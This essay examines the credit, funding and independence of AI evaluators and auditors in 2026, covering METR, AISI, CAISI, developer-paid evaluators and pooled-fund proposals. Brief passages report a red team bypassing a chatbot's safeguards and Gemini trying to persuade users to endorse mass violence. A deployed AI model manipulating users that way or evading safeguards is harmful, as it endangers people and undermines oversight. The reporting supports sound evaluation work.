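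The new track had its own rules, and its papers appeared in the conference's proceedings. It drew 484 submissions in its first year (Vanschoren and Yeung, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*, 2021) and 1,995 in 2025 (NeurIPS, *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs*, 2025). In 2024 the track accepted 25.3 per cent of 1,820 submissions, almost the same rate as the main programme's 25.8 per cent. It therefore accepted about 460 papers, some 30 times as many as in a typical year before the track existed. The whole field grew in those years, and some of the papers would otherwise have appeared elsewhere, but people who build tests now seem to have a prominent place to publish.

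It is less clear whether a paper in this track brings as much prestige as one in the main programme. In 2021, Sambasivan and colleagues had complained that AI conferences relegated datasets to tracks outside the mainstream, and a separate track can look like another example of this. Aroyo, who worked on that study, later helped to chair the track. In 2025, Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues still observed in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks* that new algorithms often get most of the attention. However, the track gave its own best-paper awards every year from 2021 to 2024, according to NeurIPS (2025).

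The available figures suggest that auditors have gained less from the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track than test builders have. Its first call for papers invited audits of existing datasets, but 84 per cent of the papers accepted in 2025 introduced new datasets for a benchmark or evaluation, according to NeurIPS. Audits that only examined someone else's data or test would be in the other 16 per cent, along with every other kind of paper. This may not reflect reviewers' preferences, because NeurIPS has not said how many audits it received. However, some authors it surveyed complained that reviewers cared more about new methods than about practical importance, which would put routine audits at a disadvantage.

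The organisers renamed the track the Evaluations and Datasets Track for 2026. NeurIPS (2026) defines evaluation to include auditing and red teaming, and welcomes negative results and critical analyses. Papers don't have to introduce a model or beat an earlier result. These changes address several of the auditors' complaints, but the first decisions under the new rules were due on 24 September 2026, too recently to have affected many careers.

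### Why people cite benchmarks more than audits

A popular benchmark brings its creators more citations each time a new model is tested on it, without further work on their part, because researchers who report a score normally cite the paper that introduced the test. Wei reports that nearly all papers on large language models use MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and that every paper on a technique called chain-of-thought uses GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

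Model builders also have a reason to want a benchmark to succeed. In Wei's experience, every successful benchmark has had an important paper claim a victory on it. He usually offers to run his new benchmarks on other people's models, and if a model does well, its developers promote the benchmark. An auditor could make a similar offer but would be looking for faults, and few developers would advertise the result.

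But most benchmarks never become popular. Wei made one for images of diseased tissue, and it got only 40 citations. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) found that researchers concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets between 2015 and 2020, and that a handful of elite institutions had produced the dominant ones. Someone who builds a careful test for a small field may therefore get no more credit than an auditor.

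When an audit finds no failures, its main result is a single sentence giving an upper limit on the failure rate. That helps the developer but gives other researchers little to build on. If the audit does find failures, the developer may dispute the result, refuse access next time or threaten to sue.

Findings about one model also go out of date. In 2026, NeurIPS required full papers by 6 May and scheduled its decisions for 20 weeks later, by which time a developer may well have replaced the model. Benchmarks eventually stop being useful too, but until then people can use them to test newer models. An auditor can get some of this advantage by publishing a reusable method, or by studying a dataset that stays in circulation, as the LAION auditors did.

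### Public recognition

The strongest counterexample is Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's Gender Shades project, an audit which found that the performance of facial recognition systems differed by gender and skin type. Witnesses cited it before the US Congress, newspapers reported it, and Widder thinks it is now probably one of the best-known examples of an ethical failure in AI. It criticised particular systems, which should be risky if the argument about opponents is right. But it also had a simple result that anyone could understand, and it pointed to a problem wider than any one product.

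Such recognition doesn't guarantee job security. In Widder's account, Google later fired Gebru while she was trying to publish a paper on the environmental costs and biases of large language models. Widder also points out that Google promoted model cards, which Gebru helped invent, on its own blog, but that some later Google publications discuss them without citing the original paper. She therefore missed out on some academic credit despite being well known.

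In 2026 a few evaluators became much more visible. For example, the press quoted the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack by name. Such attention tends to follow dramatic incidents, so someone who spends a week confirming that an ordinary system works probably gets little of it.

### Which testers get too little credit

Settling the matter would require following people with similar training into model building, test building and auditing, and comparing their pay, promotions and citations some years later. None of the studies above does this. Their interviews are good evidence that many people in the field think data and ethics work has low status, but weaker evidence of what testers earn or how far they are promoted.

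The complaint that testing and auditing earn too little credit now looks wrong for the makers of widely used benchmarks, judging by publications and citations. It is most plausible for people who audit one system at a time, document models for release, or search carefully and find nothing, because citation counts and payments per report capture little of their work. This is still mainly an argument from incentives. Gender Shades made its authors famous, but hardly any auditor can plan on finding something so striking.

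## How much money and how many people testing receives

Some evaluators had begun raising far more money even before the Hugging Face investigation brought them public attention. Their budgets are still tiny compared with what developers spend on computing. But the published figures mix tax filings, donors' promises, investments and government plans, so dividing one by another can easily give a ratio that is wrong by a factor of ten.

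### Non-profits and companies

Estimates of METR's funding depend on what is counted. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that a funding initiative had raised about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration with METR and RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, including about $17 million for METR. But METR's tax filing shows only $13.6 million in contributions for 2024, according to CNBC (2026). Donors were probably paying the $17 million over several years.

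A year later METR was still looking for money. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes three main lines of work, on capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring, and estimates that each could make good use of about $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in total. On 14 August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. If donors pay this over three years, METR will receive about $24 million a year. If they pay it over five, it will receive about $14 million a year, hardly more than it received in 2024.

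METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. It has to pay for good security as well as testing, as does anyone who handles unreleased models. In 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models, and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got no sensitive information. But METR also uses a significant number of free tokens from AI companies, which may not be counted in its contributions.

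Vals AI is a for-profit company that builds benchmarks for work in fields such as law, banking and medicine. In August its chief executive announced that investors had put in $40 million, valuing the company at $400 million (Krishnan 2026, *Series A*). CNBC reports that the company's staff grew during the year from eight to about 30. The $40 million is an investment rather than a yearly budget, and some of it will presumably pay for marketing and sales, because investors expect a return. It is also not a figure for safety testing, because most of the company's benchmarks measure whether a model does useful work, although the company has begun to release tests of risks such as cyberattacks.

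Krishnan writes that the industry has invested trillions in generating intelligence and comparatively little in measuring it. He sells measurement, so he has a financial interest in this claim, but the government figures also support it.

### Government institutes

AISI is one of the best-funded government testers. The UK's science and technology department, DSIT (2025), planned to give it £66 million in the 2025/26 financial year and £60 million in each of the next four years, a total of £240 million over those four years.

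DSIT intended the money to maintain the institute's current operations, but a fixed sum buys less each year. With inflation at 2 per cent, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26. That is about a sixth less than the institute's 2025/26 budget, and it will probably have more to test by then.

The government has since promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, this would raise its budget from £60 million to £100 million a year. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports a further £40 million for a new unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. In the same Budget, the government put £140 million into a fund for British AI companies, slightly less than the £160 million in new money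 for testing and investigation.

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the institute's backing at £360 million. This is more than DSIT's plan for all five years, so it presumably includes money from the institute's early days. The newspaper also reported that the institute had roughly 100 employees in May 2026 and that staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year.

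These figures allow a rough check on whether the institute's work is labour-intensive. If all 100 employees earned the maximum, their salaries would total £14.5 million, about a quarter of the year's £60 million. AISI gets much less money than developers do, but it probably spends well under half of it on its own staff, even counting leaders' higher salaries, pensions and payroll taxes. The rest presumably goes on computing, contracts and grants to other organisations, and some of those contracts and grants will pay for testers too.

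Its American counterpart, CAISI, has a much smaller budget. The congressional agreement for 2026, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*, gives "no less than" $55 million to AI research at NIST, CAISI's parent agency, and "up to" $10 million of that to CAISI. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for NIST's work to be prioritised, treats the $10 million as already allocated.

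*NIST Budget Update*, by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), gives CAISI's current funding as $11 million. The administration has asked Congress to raise this to $28 million for 2027 while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $844 million to $729 million. Congress had not made a final decision by June 2026. Even the higher figure would be about a third of AISI's £60 million. It would also pay for CAISI's work outside safety testing, which includes studying Chinese models and promoting the use of American AI abroad.

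The European Union's AI Office has more power than either institute. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), by Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, describes it as the first regulator with binding authority over frontier AI, from August 2026. Founders Pledge argues that the office lacked the capacity to enforce its own standards on manipulation, so it gave $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research, two non-profits that were developing or running manipulation tests for the office. METR also has a small contract to advise the office on the risk of losing control of AI.

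Founders Pledge was explaining its own grants and had a reason to stress the gap they filled. Still, it is striking that a regulator for 27 countries needed a charity's help to prepare for its new powers, and that the sums involved may have been smaller than the cost of timing people on METR's first set of tasks.

### One ratio and its faults

Comparisons with the cost of building AI systems usually start with developers' spending on computing. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023.

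On the testing side, AISI's £60 million is about $80 million at the exchange rate that The New York Times used. Adding CAISI's $11 million and METR's $71 million gives $162 million, and

$40,000 million / $162 million ≈ 247.

By this calculation, Anthropic alone spends almost $250 on computing for every dollar that the three testing bodies receive. The figures are accurate enough, but their ratio is a poor measure of the funding gap between testing and building AI systems.

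One fault in the ratio is that METR's commitments will probably last several years. Spreading them over three cuts the testing total to $115 million and raises the ratio to about 350. A larger error makes the ratio too high. Anthropic's computers also answer customers' requests, so much of the $40 billion pays for that service rather than for building new models. If half of it went on development, which is only an assumption, the ratio would fall to about 175.

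Comparing figures from different years can distort the ratio even more. Dividing Anthropic's 2026 spending rate by METR's $13.6 million from 2024 gives a ratio of nearly 3,000. But Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold each year, which implies roughly $1.7 billion in 2024 and a ratio of about 130 for that year.

The testing total counts some money twice because it includes both METR's budget and that of AISI, one of METR's listed funders. It leaves out other evaluators and the free computing that companies provide, and it includes some research and advice that are not testing.

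The gap in staff is much smaller than the gap in money. AISI, METR and Vals AI together have fewer than 180 people, while CNBC describes the leading developers as employing thousands. A developer with 5,000 employees would outnumber the three organisations by about 28 to 1. Most of the difference between 28 and 247 comes from developers' spending on chips and electricity. This is consistent with testing taking more human work per dollar than building, although many of a developer's employees work in sales and other jobs unrelated to building models.

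### What developers spend on their own testing

The ratio's most serious fault is that it counts all of Anthropic's spending as building, when developers also do a great deal of testing themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how they divide their computing power, and included a snapshot of the company's own division. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6 per cent of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July.

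Anthropic's safety work uses computing worth more than the combined funding of AISI, CAISI and METR, unless research and development accounts for less than 7 per cent of the company's $40 billion. That threshold is about $2.7 billion, and 6 per cent of it is $162 million. If research and development takes half of the $40 billion, safety work would use about $1.2 billion of computing a year. Counting that as testing lowers the ratio to about 14.

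| What the calculation counts | Testing | Building | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three outside bodies, with all of METR's commitments in one year | $162 million | $40 billion | about 250 to 1 |
| The same, with METR's commitments spread over three years | $115 million | $40 billion | about 350 to 1 |
| Only half of Anthropic's compute counted as building | $115 million | $20 billion | about 175 to 1 |
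| Anthropic's own safety compute moved from building to testing | $1.3 billion | $18.8 billion | about 14 to 1 |

The last row probably overstates testing's share, because "safety work" can include research on how to train models to behave, as well as checks on whether they do. But a developer may also leave out some tests of ability by counting them as ordinary product work. The 6 per cent figure is Anthropic's own estimate and covers a single week. The company plans to let embedded evaluators monitor such figures.

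The 6 per cent figure measures computing, so it could badly misstate safety's share of the staff. If testing does use relatively more human work, as claimed, safety's share of Anthropic's researchers should be higher than 6 per cent. A count of published papers would differ again, because it gives a cheap dataset audit the same weight as a study that trained a large model.

OpenAI has published a figure of about 20 per cent for the computing overhead of its new safety monitoring, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. At 20 per cent, work that used to take $100 of computing now takes $120, so monitoring accounts for a sixth of the new total. This figure measures something different from Anthropic's 6 per cent, because monitoring continues for as long as the system runs, whereas a test before release ends. The two figures therefore do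 not show that OpenAI tests three times as much as Anthropic.

The figure is also unrelated to OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to research on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in 2024. The pledge would have shrunk as a share of OpenAI's compute anyway, because it was based on a fixed amount. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold each year, so a fifth of one year's compute in 2023 would be less than 1 per cent of a year's compute in 2026.

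Neither company's percentage shows how many people test its models, what they earn or how many hours they spend reading transcripts. At least one staffing figure is available for embedded evaluators. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will provide a team of six for four months, which is two person-years of work. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

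### Comparisons with other industries

People who think AI testing gets too few resources often compare AI with other industries. The New York Times notes that governments have mostly not created systems to review AI as they have for drugs and cars, and Krishnan compares AI with finance and health care. These comparisons are useful, but it is easy to compare the wrong organisations.

A drug company has to test a new medicine on people before it can sell it, so the trials are part of the cost of developing the drug. A regulator then reviews the results. In AI, a developer's own testing corresponds to the trials, and for Anthropic this is somewhere within that 6 per cent of compute. A body such as the EU AI Office plays the regulator's role. Comparing the cost of drug trials with METR's budget would make AI testing look far more neglected than it is.

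Chip designers check a design very thoroughly before manufacture because they can't alter a circuit once it is in silicon. A chatbot's developer can update it after release, so the developer has less reason to find every fault first. But later updates aren't enough if anyone can download the model's weights, because the developer can't recall the copies, or if a single failure would be catastrophic.

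Standards for aircraft software require more evidence for a program whose failure could crash the plane than for one whose failure would only inconvenience the crew. Two programs that cost the same to write may therefore need very different amounts of checking. If AI developers followed the same principle, they would test a model that can carry out cyberattacks much more heavily than an equally expensive one that can't.

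Financial audits are the closest match for an outside evaluation, since an independent firm checks what a company reports about itself. But auditors work from established accounting rules and from records that the company's staff have already put in order, and the audit fee doesn't cover that bookkeeping. AI evaluators often have to write the test and decide what counts as a failure before they can begin checking, so the same share of a developer's spending would buy less checking than in accounting.

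### Whether the money is enough

Testing could get far less money than building and still have enough. The best argument that it has too little is based on how much work testers have to do. Founders Pledge describes the government testers as small teams that must expand quickly, because they have to test for the right risks, make results comparable between models and learn from earlier rounds. Krishnan adds that developers now produce models faster than evaluators can build tests for them.

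These demands multiply each other. If five developers each released four major models a year, and every model needed a separate assessment for each of five kinds of risk, that would make 100 assessments. If each took one person three weeks, as METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring did, all 100 would take about six and a half person-years. Doubling both the number of models and the number of risks would raise that to 26. This example is hypothetical, but a budget that stayed at £60 million while the numbers of models and risks rose would cover less of the work each year.

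The amount of testing needed does not depend on how much developers spend on construction. A developer that opens a second data centre to serve the same model to more customers has no new model to test. This is a good reason not to demand that testing budgets rise in step with spending on chips.

A developer with more customers may still need to do more testing, though. Suppose a chatbot answers a billion queries a day and its developer will tolerate 1,000 harmful answers. The failure rate must be below one in a million, and showing that takes about 3 million trials without a harmful answer. If use doubles and the developer still tolerates only 1,000 harmful answers a day, the rate has to halve and the number of trials has to double to 6 million, so testing grows in proportion to use. But 6 million trials are only 0.3 per cent of the 2 billion queries the chatbot would then answer each day,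 so for short answers that a machine can grade, adequate testing might cost a tiny fraction of what it costs to run the model.

A better sign of inadequate funding is a useful test that nobody could afford to run. For example, Kapoor and colleagues mostly paid for one run per task, and Arnal and colleagues repeated only some of their tests because of the cost. The manipulation tests for the EU AI Office needed charitable money shortly before a legal deadline. In November 2025, METR said it hoped to begin tracking unintended behaviour in models systematically, and asked for donations to support this and its other plans.

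Other gaps may have different causes. METR's list of updates for March to early November 2026 includes eight reviews or tests of a particular company's models, risk reports or monitoring systems. Six concern Anthropic, two concern OpenAI, and none concerns Google, Meta or xAI, although METR has worked with Google and Meta in the past. More staff might have allowed more reviews, but METR can do this kind of work only with a company that cooperates. Its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report appeared on 20 October and 5 November, by which time Anthropic had released another model. The delay could come from a shortage of staff or from the time it takes to agree on what to publish.

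Small teams can also find serious problems. According to The New York Times, AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and its red team got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to talk users into endorsing mass violence, even though it refused the same request when users made it directly. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance rate on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

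These successes show that a modest budget can expose serious problems, but it may not be enough to show that such problems have become rare. An institute that breaks every model it tests is doing its job well, but it can't yet tell the public that any of those models is safe.

METR's recent fundraising suggests that donors can close a funding gap quickly. It asked for about $15 million for its main work in 2026 and raised commitments of almost five times that. CNBC quotes the head of Fathom, a policy non-profit, who expects an "influx of capital" into the field. Staff may be harder to find than money. The New York Times reports that many of AISI's staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to work there. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the institute, sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and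 was heading for a valuation of $900 billion by May 2026. The extra £120 million will help AISI compete for such people only if the government lets it pay salaries above £145,000.

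## Who pays for independent testing

METR's donors and British taxpayers pay for tests that mostly benefit other people. Developers and their customers have far more money at stake in AI and could easily pay instead. But they may have too little incentive to buy enough testing, and the public may have little reason to trust the tests they do buy.

### Why developers may buy too little testing

Suppose an outside test of a new model costs $1 million and has a 5 per cent chance of finding a serious fault. The fault would do $100 million of harm if nobody found it, and repairing it would cost $2 million. On average the test is worth

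0.05 × ($100 million − $2 million) = $4.9 million

to society as a whole, almost five times its price. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, the test is worth just 0.05 × ($10 million − $2 million) = $400,000 to the developer, which saves money by not testing.

In general, a developer gains from a test only if

*p*(*sH* − *R*) > *C*,

where *p* is the chance of finding the fault, *H* is the harm it would do, *s* is the developer's share of that harm, *R* is the cost of the repair and *C* is the price of the test. With the other figures unchanged, the developer has to bear more than 22 per cent of the harm before the test pays for itself. An outside tester bears almost none of it, so the work makes no financial sense unless somebody pays. Selling the results is hard too, because one buyer can pass them on to everyone else. That gives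 private testing firms a reason to keep results to themselves, which leaves the public less informed.

A repair can be expensive if it delays a release while competitors carry on. Regulators, journalists and lawyers can also use a written finding against the developer, whereas a developer that never looked for faults can truthfully say it knew of none.

Buyers also struggle to tell a good audit from a bad one. A careful auditor who charges $200,000 and a careless one who charges $20,000 may both report finding nothing serious. If customers can't tell the two reports apart, a developer gains nothing from hiring the careful auditor. Auditors could show the difference by publishing how many trials they ran and how long they spent, but most of the reports that Staufer and colleagues examined didn't specify the resources used.

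### Customers, insurers, courts and reputation

Some of these incentives can favour testing. Businesses that buy AI want to know whether it does their work properly, and investors in Vals AI are betting that these businesses will pay to find out. This may explain why most of the company's benchmarks measure usefulness. A bank has good reason to pay for a test of how well a model reads contracts, but much less reason to pay for one that checks whether a stranger could use the model to attack a hospital.

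Lawsuits make a developer pay for more of the harm it causes, and insurance can charge the developer for that risk in advance. An insurer that expects to pay for a developer's mistakes has a reason to demand tests before it sets a premium. For much the same reason, fire insurers in the United States backed Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in the 1890s. AI insurers have a shorter record of claims and will presumably cap what they pay out.

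Neither liability nor insurance works well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a developer with $10 billion in assets and no insurance causes $1 trillion of harm, it can pay at most 1 per cent, whatever a court orders. The market is therefore likely to supply too few tests, especially for the worst outcomes.

Reputation can be a stronger motive than either. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit outside evaluators, during a public argument about whether they could control their models. Both may also soon sell shares to the public. But publicly hiring an evaluator can improve a company's reputation whether or not the evaluator is strict. Who chooses the evaluator and who decides what gets published therefore matter as much as the amount of funding.

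### Payment by the developer

The quickest way to fund an evaluator is for the developer to pay. On 18 September, six days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would provide some. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes red teaming, testing safeguards and assessing whether models behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work.

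Anthropic chose Accenture and pays it directly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic justified this by the importance and urgency of the work, and said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Anthropic had already proposed this in a policy framework in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

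Accenture has a good deal of other business with Anthropic. The two formed a joint business group in December 2025, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture sells a security product that runs on Claude, and it expected its work with AI partners such as Anthropic and OpenAI to more than double in a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*.

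A harsh report on Claude could cost Accenture more than an evaluation contract, because it would damage a product that Accenture recommends to its clients. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what makes an evaluator independent. One of their minimum conditions was that the evaluator have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers, and Accenture plainly has such business. The contract is not exclusive, so Accenture can also evaluate other developers, which would make it less dependent on Anthropic but no less dependent on the industry.

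Developers and evaluators have also argued over who controls publication. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. One proposal was for company staff to watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

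Anthropic has since set out three tiers of evaluator, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes:

1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact some of it, and they can object to the redactions in public.
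3. Those in the third have similar publication rights and nearly the same access as employees.

So far only METR is known to be in the third tier. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews biological risks, is in the first, and Anthropic says it will consider moving it up after its current review. This lets Anthropic learn whether it can trust a new evaluator with secrets, but it also means the evaluator may have to please Anthropic with its first report before it can publish freely.

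A developer that dislikes a paid evaluator's report can hire someone else next time. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the worry to CNBC as a question any auditor might ask after an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?"

### Lessons from credit ratings and company audits

Companies have paid for judgements on their own finances for decades, so researchers have been able to study the effects. Credit-rating agencies used to earn their money by selling ratings to investors, but in the early 1970s they began to charge the companies whose bonds they rated. Moody's switched first, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings before and after S&P switched. While only Moody's charged the companies, S&P rated the same bonds lower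 than Moody's did. After S&P switched, its ratings rose to match. The rise came in bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where S&P had the strongest incentive to be generous.

This is good evidence that payment changes judgements, because the comparison with Moody's ratings of the same bonds accounts for differences between bonds. It doesn't prove that the higher ratings were wrong.

Studies of company audits are less damning. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) tested whether auditors who earned large consulting fees from a client were less willing to warn that it might go out of business. They found no significant link, which they attributed to auditors having more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than they could gain from pleasing one client.

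The best-known failure was at Enron, an American energy company that paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts, and Andersen soon followed. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, and set up a board to inspect auditors, funded mainly by fees on listed companies. Companies still pay for their own audits, but their managers have less control over who does them.

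AI evaluators mostly lack those protections. Investors who lose money can sue an accounting firm that approved false accounts, but a person harmed by an AI model may have no obvious claim against the firm that tested it. No inspector checks whether evaluators did their job. The pressures that DeFond and colleagues thought kept company auditors honest are therefore weaker for AI evaluators. Accenture's other business with Anthropic is also the kind that the 2002 reforms tried to restrict.

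### Donations and free tokens

METR relies on donations and says it takes no money from AI companies, nor any donation made by or at the direction of a frontier developer's employees. It did not charge OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, have still questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's published rule on donations covers developers' staff but does not mention investors.

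Donors can have their own agenda as well. People who give to METR presumably share its concern about losing control of AI, and this may affect the risks METR studies first. But they gain nothing obvious from a favourable report on a particular company. Adan and colleagues count a grant as under the evaluator's control for the period it covers, unlike free computing from a developer, though the evaluator has to find another grant when it ends.

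Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others have given METR free tokens, according to METR's *Featured Research*. A developer unhappy with METR could stop supplying tokens or stop giving it access. METR and Redwood said they changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments, although they stood by their findings.

Since October, six METR employees have worked inside Anthropic, using company equipment and with nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should own no shares in the company they examine. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that they should not depend on the company financially or operationally. METR employees who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings,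 but it can redact material that falls into narrow categories agreed in advance.

METR's first report under similar terms suggests how much those categories can cover. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that it could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers go faster. METR could say that material had been redacted, and it listed what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, which they often don't with a company's own reports. But they can't check the reasoning, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

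An earlier review shows that a critical report need not end a reviewer's relationship with a developer. In May, METR (2026) examined a section of an Anthropic report which argued that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. This criticism of the argument does not mean that METR thought the risk was high. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. One case is weak evidence, though, and a developer that fears criticism may never invite an outside reviewer.

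Evaluators also need AI companies' employees to be willing to talk to them, and donors can't pay for that. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed Balesni's suggestion that it would cut corners on safety. Whoever is right, employees may now hesitate to speak to evaluators. METR has proposed private interviews with staff as a condition of its work, and the researchers ask in their letter for protection from retaliation.

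### Government budgets

Economists usually recommend using taxes to fund things that benefit everybody but that few people would buy for themselves. If a government pays for testing, officials choose the tests, and a developer can't stop the evaluator's salary after a bad report. The developer can often still refuse access, as Anthropic did when it left AISI out of the tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. The government also decides what its institute may publish, and it may prefer to withhold findings about a weakness that criminals could exploit or a problem at a company it hopes to attract.

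Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A large bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider does, so examiners work inside it to spot dangerous ones early. The biggest difference seems to be that a bank can't choose its regulator's examiners or send them away, while Anthropic invited METR and has no general legal duty to keep it there.

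A government can choose the examiner without paying for the work from general taxes. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, gets nearly all its money from fees it charges those banks.

### Pooled funds and levies

A pooled fund for AI could work in much the same way. Each developer would pay in, and a separate body would choose the evaluators. No such fund existed when Anthropic hired Accenture. Developers would not need to contribute much. A levy of 0.1 per cent on Anthropic's computing costs, which are running at almost $40 billion a year, would raise about $40 million, roughly half AISI's annual budget before its latest increase.

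The best evidence for this arrangement comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to commission an environmental audit each year, and they chose and paid the auditor themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with several hundred factories. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other people to repeat some measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy.

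Under the old system, many auditors reported pollution readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were well above it. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories also polluted less, presumably because they could no longer count on a clean report.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from pooling the money. The repeat measurements may have mattered a great deal, and they are easier to make on a chimney than on a language model. A second team could still reread a random sample of an AI evaluator's transcripts or, if the developer kept the old model available, rerun some of the evaluator's tests.

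A fund that the developers controlled would lose much of the benefit, because they could still steer work towards lenient evaluators. Each developer would also be tempted to let its rivals pay if contributions were voluntary, so a compulsory levy may be necessary.

### Licensed evaluators and the new laws

Fathom, a policy non-profit, has proposed that governments license private evaluators to test whether developers meet set safety criteria. It calls these evaluators independent verification organisations. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators may come to depend on large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". If a regulator can withdraw their licences, evaluators risk losing business by being too lenient as well as by being too strict. But developers who can choose among licensed firms may still look for the most lenient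 one, so the value of licensing depends on how well the regulator checks the evaluators.

The strongest federal commitment so far is the voluntary, one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September. It includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures but doesn't say how the reviews should work, and it remains unsettled who should fund the evaluators. A company could apparently keep its promise by hiring a consultant that can't publish without the company's permission.

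The proposed FRONTIER Act would go further. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House in July. One of its key provisions covers licensed evaluators. Fathom helped draft the language, and OpenAI told one of the sponsors that it supported the provision. Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

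In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that Anthropic and OpenAI had supported. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. A registry makes it easier to identify auditors, but it doesn't by itself show whether they are competent.

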